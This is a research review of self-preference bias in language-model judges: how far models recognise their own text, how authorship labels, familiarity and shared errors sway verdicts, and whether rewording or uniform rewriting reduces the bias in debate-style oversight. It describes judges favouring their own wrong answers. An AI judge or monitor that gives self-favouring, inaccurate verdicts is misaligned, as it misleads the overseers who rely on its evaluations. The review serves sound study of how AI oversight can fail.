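In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) got an even more negative result with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then read every text and picked its author from a list of the ten models. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both lengths, while random guessing would give 10%. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four ever did so for a long one.

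When the models guessed who had written the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. In the written reasoning for their guesses, the models often linked high-quality text to these families, so they seem to have guessed based on reputation.

This test also requires a model to know its own name. Bai and colleagues quote one example of GPT-5's reasoning in which it dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that hadn't been released yet. A judge could fail the test for this reason and still favour its own writing.

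### Why the format of the question matters

Bai and colleagues also showed the models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Nine texts in ten came from other models, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Most answered "no" to nearly everything, and in one case GPT-5's reasoning was that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Panickssery and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-4, which denied writing almost every summary when shown them one at a time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim authorship too often.

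A judge that nearly always answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a text may still recognise its own writing. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own text and 1% for another model's. It will answer "no" both times, and a researcher who counts answers will conclude that it can't recognise itself. Panickssery and colleagues instead divided the probability for the judge's own text by the sum of the two. That gives 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80, which looks like good recognition. Showing both texts at once has a similar effect, because the judge has to choose one as its own.

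Showing texts in pairs has the opposite weakness, because a model can answer by picking the better text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, testing up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. They showed texts singly or in pairs, and placed them either inside the user's message or as if they were earlier replies by the model.

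Models recognised their own text better when it was paired with another text than when they saw it alone. But in pairs, the models that most often identified their own text also most often judged it better, and differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of task. For single texts the range was 4% to 75%, but most scores were near chance, which weakens any correlation.

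But many models do seem to have some ability to tell their own text from that of an equally capable rival. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, to estimate how well each model would recognise its own text when the rival had the same rating. For pairs shown in the user's message, the estimate was above chance in 21 of 23 cases, and clearly so in 17. These estimates are rough, because two models with the same overall rating can differ in how well they write code or summaries, and the researchers didn't control for length or correctness.

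Models can rely heavily on length to recognise their own text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that a small chat model could tell its own text from human text and, in most tests, from other models' text. When they cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but it mostly lost the ability to tell it from another chat model's.

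Before chat training, the same model did no better than chance, even at telling its own text from human text. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model learns to recognise its own writing during the later stages of training, when it works with its own outputs.

Debates like those run by Khan and colleagues limit the length of each contribution, so judges can infer less from length about which model wrote it than they can with open-ended answers. Leaving aside any clues in the content, judges in such debates should therefore find it harder to recognise their own text than these experiments suggest.

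### Recognition that doesn't reach the answer

A judge might detect that a text is its own without reporting it. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked three models with about 8 billion parameters whether they had written a given text. Their average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, no better than guessing. But when a model reads a text, its final layer produces a long list of numbers, and these lists had a different structure for the model's own text than for text by others.

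Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to find which directions in this space were typical of the model's own text and which of others'. They checked which set each new text fitted better and altered the model's internal state so that it gave the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83.25% for Qwen, 66.19% for Llama and 88.01% for a DeepSeek model.

However, the researchers' comparison made these decisions, much like an attribution classifier that reads internal states instead of words. The result shows that the internal states contain information about the author, but not that the model uses it when judging quality. The method was also much better at separating Qwen's text from human text (99.5%) than from Llama's (65.7%).

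Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama 3's internal state that controls whether the model claims to have written a text. Adding the direction made the model claim any text, and subtracting it made the model disown any text. When they removed the direction altogether, the model claimed fewer than 30% of the texts instead of about half. They could also change which of two texts the model said it had written by applying the direction to the words of just one.

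The texts that matched this direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical. The direction may partly represent "the kind of thing a chatbot writes", in which case both sides of a debate between chatbots would match it. Ackerman and Panickssery used it to change a model's claims about authorship. The experiment that would matter most for judging is a small extension of theirs, in which the direction is applied to one of two equally good arguments and the model is asked which is better.

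*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) suggests that models recognise a character when they recognise a text as their own. Chat training gives a model a default character, usually called the Assistant. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and a probability near zero that it had written human ones. It then wrote summaries as a librarian, a pirate and 20 other characters. When answering as the Assistant, it gave a probability of 89% that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 5% that it had written the pirate's, although it had written both.

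In a debate, a debater told to argue hard for one side may sound less like the Assistant, so a judge running on the same model would be less likely to claim the arguments as its own. But a rewriter's plain prose may sound so much like the Assistant that the judge would claim both sides' arguments. This needn't bias the verdict if the judge is equally ready to claim each one. None of these experiments tested either effect on a debate.

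*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some models can also recognise their output by checking it against their earlier internal states, though not reliably. A judge that receives a finished transcript has no such states to check.

### What a stated author does to the verdict

In their label experiments, Chae and colleagues told the judge who made each item, so it didn't have to recognise its own work. They reused the selections of story ingredients. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had rated almost equally when it didn't know the source. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection separately on a scale from 1 to 7, three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with the label "another language model", which gave 4,800 ratings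 across all ten judges.

The average ratings were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label alone made a difference of 0.43 points. Its effect was larger for originality (0.53) and for how well the ingredients depended on each other (0.57) than for coherence (0.29). All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the "another language model" label. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label and lower ratings under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower ratings with either label, but the drop was larger for "another language model".

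The real author made no difference in this experiment. It could hardly have made one, because the researchers had paired texts that the judge already rated alike, and those ratings would have included any bias towards its own text. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether judges favour their own text when it is unlabelled.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, first rewrote all of them in one style. The "own" label still raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.116, so a judge doesn't raise every score for a text it thinks it wrote. Rewriting debate transcripts in a uniform style therefore gives no protection against a label that is still attached.

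The judges in these experiments rated one item at a time, whereas a debate judge compares two. If a label raised one side's rating and lowered the other's, both changes would shift the comparison in the same direction.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports a related effect outside judging. In word-association tasks, models linked positive words with their own names, their developers and their developers' chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to that identity.

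This seems to conflict with the medical rankings, where revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. One possible reason is that a judge can recognise its own text from a model's name only if it knows its own name, and GPT-5's denial that GPT-5 existed suggests that some judges don't. A judge that is told a text is "your own selection" doesn't need to know its name.

### Training a judge to claim another model's text

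Labels show that a belief about authorship can change a verdict. It is harder to test whether a belief formed from the text alone does the same. To try this, St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, then used them as judges. Each judge ranked answers to the 805 everyday requests in AlpacaEval, a widely used test. After training on pairs of texts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

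To check whether training had only made the judges more sensitive to style, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model. In both cases the preference followed the false claim of authorship. After training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked the larger model's answers 0.33 places higher.

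This is the best evidence so far that recognising a text can cause a judge to favour it, but there is a simpler explanation. The training rewards a model for picking one particular author's text from each pair of responses, and the model may keep doing so when it judges, without attributing either text to an author. Consistent with this, the effect was largest when the training format most resembled the judging task. A useful control would be to train a model to pick out Qwen's text using a question that doesn't ask which text "you" wrote, then test whether its preference for Qwen's answers rises as much.

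Even if the stronger reading is right, the experiment only shows how judges behave when trained to recognise their own text. Judges without that training are worse at recognising it, and their accuracy varies widely.

### Familiarity without recognition

Wataoka and colleagues argue that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people voted on two models' answers to the same request, and compared those votes with the verdicts of eight judge models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers measure bias as the difference between these two rates, which was 0.520 for GPT-4, the largest of the eight.

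This calculation probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. In the other 278, they preferred an answer from what was usually a weaker model. Those pairs are likely to contain a higher share of close calls and careless votes, which even a fair judge would agree with less often.

To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which they could do for six open models. Most of these models favoured the more predictable answer, four of them more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six models voted about the same way in both groups, so for those models authorship added little or nothing to the effect of predictability.

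This is strong evidence against recognition in those judges, but all six were small models from 2023 with little ability to recognise their own text. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test it because its developer doesn't release the necessary probabilities. In Awuni and colleagues' newer panel of judges, adjusting for predictability reduced the family-preference coefficient by 61%, which is also consistent with familiarity causing the preference but doesn't prove it.

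Models don't seem to use predictability to decide whether they wrote a text. In all four of Ackerman and Panickssery's collections, the Llama 3 chat model's own text was more predictable to it than human text. It would often have identified its own text more accurately by relying on this difference, but the correlation between relative perplexity and its answers about authorship never exceeded 0.16. Asvin G. found that Llama-3.1-70B classified famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although it could predict them very well. Familiarity and recognition therefore seem to be separate processes, and both could affect a judge.

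Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much, for two reasons. First, a judge's own selections of story ingredients should have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges showed no clear preference for them. But people had written the ingredients, so the wording was no more familiar in one selection than in another. Second, familiarity can't explain why a label changes the rating of an unchanged item. That is true, but the effect of labels is a different bias.

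Different models may also find largely the same texts familiar. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, film or scientific paper. Each model had written one of the competing descriptions, so Żatuchin could compare how often a model chose its own text over the human one with how often it chose another model's.

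For products, the figures were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three types of item, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect an advantage of five points, but it provides little evidence about smaller advantages or about models released after 2024.

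A taste that all models share would cancel out in a debate between two models, because both sides would benefit. But it would put a person at a disadvantage when arguing against a model, and using an unrelated model as the judge wouldn't prevent this.

### Similar errors

A judge may also favour a text because it makes the same mistakes as the author. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Simply counting matching answers would make any two accurate models look alike, since both are mostly right. They therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

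$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two unrelated models that are right as often as these two. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on a correct answer in 25% of cases and on the same wrong answer in about 8%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.33. If the two models agree 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.27 / 0.67, or 0.4. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

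Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, since good models resemble one another. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

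A judge could favour models that resemble it without recognising their text or preferring their style, because those models more often give the answer the judge would give. Żatuchin finds a similar ambiguity in an older experiment in which four models answered questions after reading two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and the other written by a model. The models favoured passages they had written themselves by an extra 14.8 percentage points, but this may just be because those passages agreed with the answers they would already have given.

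Assigning debaters their conclusions removes part of this problem, but two models with similar weaknesses may also miss the same errors in reasoning. If a debater misapplies a statistical rule and the judge would have made the same mistake, the judge won't notice, though it might catch an error by a debater from an unrelated model. The opponent can point out the mistake, but this helps only if the judge can then see it. Goel and colleagues tested final answers, not arguments, so how much this matters in debate is uncertain.

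### What each explanation predicts for rewriting

The explanations are compatible, and different judges may be biased for different reasons. The label experiments leave little doubt that a judge's belief about authorship can change its verdict, but it is much less certain that ordinary judges form such a belief when they read two unlabelled arguments by models of similar ability.

Uniform rewriting could help to separate the explanations, but measuring the bias alone isn't enough, because it should shrink whether it comes from recognition, familiarity or a taste for the judge's own style. Researchers would also have to ask the judge which rewritten text was originally its own, and measure how predictable each text is to the judge. If recognition falls to chance but the bias stays, for instance, recognition wasn't the cause.

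| Explanation | Predicted effect of uniform rewriting on the bias | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | It shrinks as the judge loses the ability to pick out its text | Bias where the content still gives the author away |
| The judge likes the style it writes in | It shrinks, even in a judge that never recognised its text | Little, if both texts end up in the same style |
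| The judge finds its own text familiar | It shrinks as the gap in perplexity narrows | Bias towards claims that the judge finds predictable in any wording |
| The judge makes the same errors as the author | It hardly changes | Nearly all of it |

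## What happened when researchers reworded one of the two answers?

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise the wording, changing the wording should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng tested this by editing one of two answers before a judge compared them. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer made the judge less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The bias got worse when the judge rewrote its competitor's answer, even though this should have done much more to hide which model wrote each answer.

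### The reading test

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average around 4,200 words. Five models answered 2,086 questions by choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small, while Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 are much larger. Each model then acted as a judge, reading the passage, the question and two answers, and replying with the number of the answer it judged correct.

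Feng (2025) gives an example in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* based on Alfred Coppel's story "The Starbusters". The question is how a ship found its way through an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew calculated the route, supported by their efforts to plot a course. The other is that they took sightings of alien stars, supported by little more than the remark that the text mentions it. Each reason is one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

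In this format, a judge that still thinks the crew calculated the route can guess that it wrote the answer with that claim, even if it doesn't recognise any of the wording.

Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, so they could mark every verdict as right or wrong. They were most interested in harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer is wrong. An accuracy of 30% in these cases means the judge chose its own wrong answer 70% of the time.

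The larger judges were more accurate overall but overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3's answer was the correct one in 66% of its pairs, but it chose its own in 73%. The small models underrated their own answers and often rejected correct ones. In harmful cases, the larger judges' accuracy dropped the most, and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than both Llama 4 models.

Favouritism may explain only part of the drop. A harmful case is by definition a question that the judge got wrong, and the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on items they had handled badly.

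In a separate prompt, the judges also had to say which of the two answers they had written. Recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63 across 6,669 verdicts in harmful cases, so chance can't explain it. But a judge would also produce a strong correlation if it answered both questions by choosing the answer it believes is correct.

### Replacing two words in the judge's answer

The idea for the light edit came from programs that detect machine-written text. Some of these replace a few words and measure how much less predictable the text becomes to a particular model. If that model wrote the text, the drop in predictability is usually large, because the model had given the original words a high probability. Mahbub and Feng suspected that a model's recognition of its own text might be just as sensitive to small changes.

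The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, which wasn't one of the judges, pick two words in the judge's reason and suggest synonyms. It had to avoid very common words and words from the question. In the story example, "efforts to plot a course" might become "attempts to chart a course", which would still support the same option. The researchers left the competitor's answer unchanged. When they compared the two versions side by side, they couldn't tell which was the original.

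After the edit, all five judges were more accurate in harmful cases. They also recognised their own answers less often, and this effect was stronger in the larger models. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases, before | After | Own answer recognised, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
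| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are modest. Even after the edit, Mistral-Small, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS 20B chose their own wrong answer about two times in three.

These figures also give little support to the idea that accuracy rose because recognition fell. Mistral-Small recognized its own answer only 8.3% of the time, far below chance, yet it originally preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. It gained the most accuracy from the edit, 6.7 percentage points, while its recognition fell by only 1.2 points. GPT-OSS 20B lost nearly three times as much recognition but gained less than half as much accuracy. Four judges are too few to establish a pattern, and the recognition figures cover all pairs, not just harmful cases, but Mistral-Small's preference is still hard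 to explain by recognition.

#### Did the edit make the answers worse?

A judge might reject its edited answer simply because the synonyms were clumsy. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, before and after the edit, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences changed much less. OpenAI's o3 model also found almost no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Thirty hired annotators compared the two versions of 500 answers, with five people on each comparison, and showed no preference for either.

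Poorer quality is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the change, but recognition may not be either. A model's own answer consists of words that it found likely, so swapping in a synonym reduces the text's predictability more for that model than for an unrelated judge. The detection programs rely on this effect. A judge that favors predictable text would react more strongly to an edit of its own answer even if it didn't recognize the answer as its own. Measuring each answer's perplexity before and after the edit would help separate the two explanations.

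Comparing the author's verdicts with those of unrelated judges is still a useful way to choose an edit. Mahbub and Feng applied it to replacing four words, adding spelling mistakes and running a program designed to disguise authorship. They argue that a good edit changes the author's verdict a lot and other judges' verdicts very little. If the other verdicts change just as much, the edit has probably changed the quality of the answer.

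### Do the judges become more accurate overall?

In harmful cases, anything that makes a judge less attached to its own answer looks like an improvement, even if it only makes the judge more erratic. Suppose the edit caused Kimi-K2 to decide by coin toss in 16% of these cases. Its accuracy would go from 28.8% to

$$0.84 \times 28.8\% + 0.16 \times 50\% \approx 32.2\%$$

which is exactly the figure it reached. Coin tosses can't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air, because its accuracy was already above 50% and they would have lowered it.

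Discarding verdicts that change with the order of the answers can also make a judge seem more accurate. For example, a judge might choose its own wrong answer in 70 of 100 harmful cases. If the edit makes ten of those 70 verdicts depend on the order, they are dropped from the calculation. Accuracy then rises from 30% (30 of 100) to 33% (30 of 90), although the judge hasn't corrected any verdicts.

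Overall accuracy is a better test because it also includes the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right. Even an edit that only reduces bias will make some correct verdicts on those pairs wrong. In the model from Chen and colleagues, suppose the quality gap $\delta$ is −0.5 when the judge's answer is wrong and 1.5 when it is right. Cutting the bias $b$ from 0.8 to 0.4 then raises accuracy from 43% to 52% in harmful cases and lowers it from 91% to 87% in the rest. If the judge's own answer is right in 66% of pairs, as DeepSeek-V3's was, overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 points.

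Mahbub and Feng made the same two-word edit to correct answers and calculated how overall accuracy changed:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, but at least six would improve about a quarter of the time even if the edit had no effect. The size of the changes is more informative. Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS 20B gained 3.3 and 3.1 points in harmful cases and about 2.3% overall, so they can't have lost much where their own answer was right, which makes random verdicts an unlikely explanation for their gains.

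DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose in harmful cases but fell overall. If the figures in the table are percentage points, it must have lost at least four points on the pairs in which its own answer was right. Those pairs are almost twice as common as harmful cases, so each point lost there cancels out nearly two points gained in harmful cases. The edit reduced overall accuracy most in DeepSeek-V3, even though this judge seemed to need help, since Mahbub and Feng singled it out for sticking to its own wrong reasoning.

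Changing the judge's internal state instead of the text involves a similar trade-off. *Breaking the Mirror* reports that this prevented self-preference in up to 97% of cases but made verdicts unstable when the judge's preference for its own answer was justified.

In a debate, the experimenter can assign the correct side at random, so a debater from the judge's own model would be right half the time. A point gained in harmful cases would then count as much as a point lost elsewhere. An edit that slightly hurt DeepSeek-V3 on this test might therefore do better in debate.

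### Restyling computer programs

Mahbub and Feng also tried a heavier edit on short Python programs, using data from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They paired wrong solutions by two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, with correct solutions by six other models. Qwen3-Coder, which was neither a judge nor a competitor, changed the style of the code but not the comments. For example, it might turn a series of commands into a single expression. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites that changed a program's test outputs, so wrong programs stayed wrong.

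Llama-3.3-70B became more accurate against five of the six competitors and Llama-3.1-70B against three. Neither judge became less accurate against any competitor. But some of the samples seem very small. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against one competitor rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, which a single changed verdict out of six would produce.

The changes in recognition scores again don't match the gains in accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy improved most against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition score rose only from 13.6% to 14.3%. Its accuracy also rose against Llama-3.2-1B, although it had recognised none of its own programs before the edit. Llama-3.1-70B recognised more of its own programs after restyling when the competitor was Mistral 7B, but its accuracy didn't change.

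Restyling may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making mistakes in the code easier to spot. Showing the same programs to unrelated judges, as Mahbub and Feng did with the reading answers, would test this. The question also matters for debate, where rewording an argument might expose its flaws as well as hide its author.

### Rewriting the competitor's answer in the judge's words

Changing two words had reduced the bias, so Mahbub and Feng expected a full rewrite to reduce it further. They had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. But the judges recognized their original answers more often and became less accurate in harmful cases.

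Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. Once the judge can't tell the answers apart by their wording, it chooses the one it agrees with. In the story example, a judge that believes the crew calculated the route will still disagree with an answer about sighting stars, even after putting that answer in its own words. They conclude that self-preference can come from either style or opinion, and that removing the stylistic differences leaves the effect of opinion in place.

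This explains why a preference remains, but not why it grows. If style and opinion both favoured the judge's own answer, removing the stylistic advantage should have reduced the bias. The bias could grow if differences in wording had been distracting the judge from its opinion. The rewrite may also have weakened the competitor's answer, since a judge paraphrasing a case it considers wrong might drop a detail or make the claim sound less certain, even when told to keep the meaning.

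In both experiments, judges chose the edited answer less often, whether it was their own answer with synonyms swapped in or a paraphrase of the competitor's answer. A general dislike of edited text could produce both results. The checks with unrelated judges and human annotators make this unlikely for the synonyms, but they didn't cover the paraphrases. To test those, an unrelated judge would need to compare the competitor's answer before and after paraphrasing.

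The rise in recognition is even harder to interpret. After the rewrite, both answers are in the judge's words, so there is no longer a clear right answer to which one it wrote. Mahbub and Feng count the answer the judge originally produced as correct. The judge has little to distinguish the answers except the option each supports, so it will tend to pick the one it agrees with as its own. A higher score therefore doesn't show that it has become better at detecting authorship.

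This result is less discouraging for debate than it looks, because the experimenter assigns the conclusions. If shared belief is the whole explanation, a judge reading rewritten arguments would still be biased towards the side it agrees with, but not towards a particular author.

#### Does agreement matter when there is no right answer?

The later story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues offers a test of whether judges generally favour content they would have chosen themselves. Only content differed, so judges with that preference should have rated their own selections higher.

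Before any adjustment, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above other models' on a seven-point scale, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points below. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity. They also left out two judges that had put at least 81% of their ratings for every criterion on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

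This may limit where the shared-belief explanation applies, though it doesn't contradict it. Choosing one set of story ingredients doesn't imply that another set is wrong, whereas two different answers to a reading question can't both be right. Agreement probably influences judges more in debates about facts than in comparisons of taste, and debate is mostly meant for questions with a right answer.

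### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng then tested whether the judge favored its own style or its own opinion. In harmful cases, they had the judge write a reason for the competitor's correct option and the competitor write one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then had to choose between its own opinion, argued by the competitor, and the option it had rejected, argued in its own style.

The three larger judges moved towards the correct option, which now came with their own reasoning, though in most cases they kept their original choice. The two small judges moved further towards their original wrong answer, which a competitor's argument now supported. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models are better at recognising their own writing and sometimes prefer it even when it contradicts their opinion.

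Differences in the quality of the reasons could produce the same results. A large model probably writes a more convincing reason than its average competitor, so the swap gives the correct option a better defence. For a small judge, the swap usually gives the wrong option a better defence, because most of its competitors are stronger writers. A judge that followed the better argument would therefore become more accurate if it was large and less accurate if it was small. If unrelated judges changed their verdicts just as much after the swap, recognition would not be needed to explain the results.

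This test resembles debate more than Mahbub and Feng's other tests do, because each model argues for an option it didn't choose. If their interpretation is right, a strong judge will sometimes side with a debater from its own model even when it disagrees with that debater's conclusion. Rewriting every argument in the same style could reduce this bias, because the bias comes from how the argument is written. If the quality of the reasons explains the result instead, rewriting should leave most of the effect in place, and there would be no need to remove it.

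None of these tests shows what happens when both texts change, and Mahbub and Feng say they haven't explored editing both reasons. Editing only the judge's answer requires the experimenter to know which answer the judge wrote, and in a debate it would treat the two sides unequally. If judges dislike edited text, rewriting both sides should at least penalize them equally.

### How much self-preference was there to remove?

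The accuracy figures for harmful cases don't show whether a judge favours its own answer or doesn't understand the passage. To find out, Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading test with three of the original judges. As in their other experiments, they compared each judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other models' wrong answers, all in their original wording.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
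|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

Each row covers more than 2,100 wrong answers by the judge, and the middle column can be calculated from the other two. The small judges were more likely to accept another model's wrong answer than their own, so on average they had no self-preference for rewording to remove. Only Llama-4-Scout showed a clear preference for its own wrong answers. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference appeared only in the three larger models.

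The uncorrected figure can be misleading when comparing results across competitors. Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answer a probability of about 26% when the correct answer came from DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick, but about 51% when it came from one of the small models. The difference between the probabilities it gave to its own and other models' wrong answers stayed between 5.8 and 8.0 points for all four competitors, so the jump to 51% does not show that it favours itself much more against weak rivals. The small models may have given less convincing reasons for the correct option.

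For Llama-4-Scout, hiding authorship should remove at most about 6.5 of the 35.3 points, or less than a fifth. The other 28.8 points are its support for wrong answers by other models, which would remain even if authorship were perfectly hidden.

Some of the 6.5-point difference may come from agreement rather than style, because another model's wrong answer can support a different option from the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this in maths, code and MMLU, but they didn't report doing so for the reading test. If agreement explains part of the difference, the style effect that rewording could remove is even smaller.

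The rerun also casts doubt on whether the two-word edit worked by hiding authorship. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain in overall accuracy, 5.35%, but on average it didn't prefer its own wrong answers to those of other models, so hiding its authorship is unlikely to have caused the gain. Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities over both answer orders, while Mahbub and Feng dropped inconsistent verdicts, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain so large a gain.

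The rerun didn't include DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges, or any of the four extra judges. In other tests by Roytburg and colleagues, larger judges tended to keep more of their measured preference after the correction. Strong judges, which developers are more likely to use, may therefore have more self-preference for rewording to remove than the three judges in the rerun did.

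## What happens when a third model rewrites both texts?

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to uniform rewriting. They had an outside model restate both answers in one style before the judges compared them. All four judges whose scores they discuss became less biased, by between 30% and 61%. The largest reductions are the least trustworthy because they come from a pair in which one judge may have been doing little more than guessing.

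### The experiment

Both models answered 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, with a limit of 200 words per answer, not much more than the 150 words Khan and colleagues allowed a debater in each round. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the answers in an "attractive" style and in a "humorous" one, two categories from earlier research on changing a text's style. The two models judged the rewritten answers, and Chen and colleagues recalculated the DBG scores, which compare the win rate a judge gives its own answers with the win rate an outside panel gives them.

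That panel normally included DeepSeek-V3, but the researchers removed it here so that it wouldn't help assess its own prose. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash remained.

| Judge | Competitor | Style | DBG score before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
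| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The Qwen models are chat models. The two Llama models are base models, trained to predict text but not to chat, so the researchers put two worked examples before each comparison to show them what to do. Because the pairs differ in both model and style, we can't tell from these scores whether the attractive style worked better or the Llama judges were easier to correct.

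The larger judge in each pair had little bias to begin with. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 0.8 points, which is about four requests out of 500 and could easily be chance. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the two small judges.

Each pair also consists of a large and a small model from the same family, which probably write more alike than models from different developers do. Rewriting might remove more bias from a debate between models from different developers, such as a GPT and a Claude model, because their styles would differ more to begin with.

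### How much of the reduction is a change in bias?

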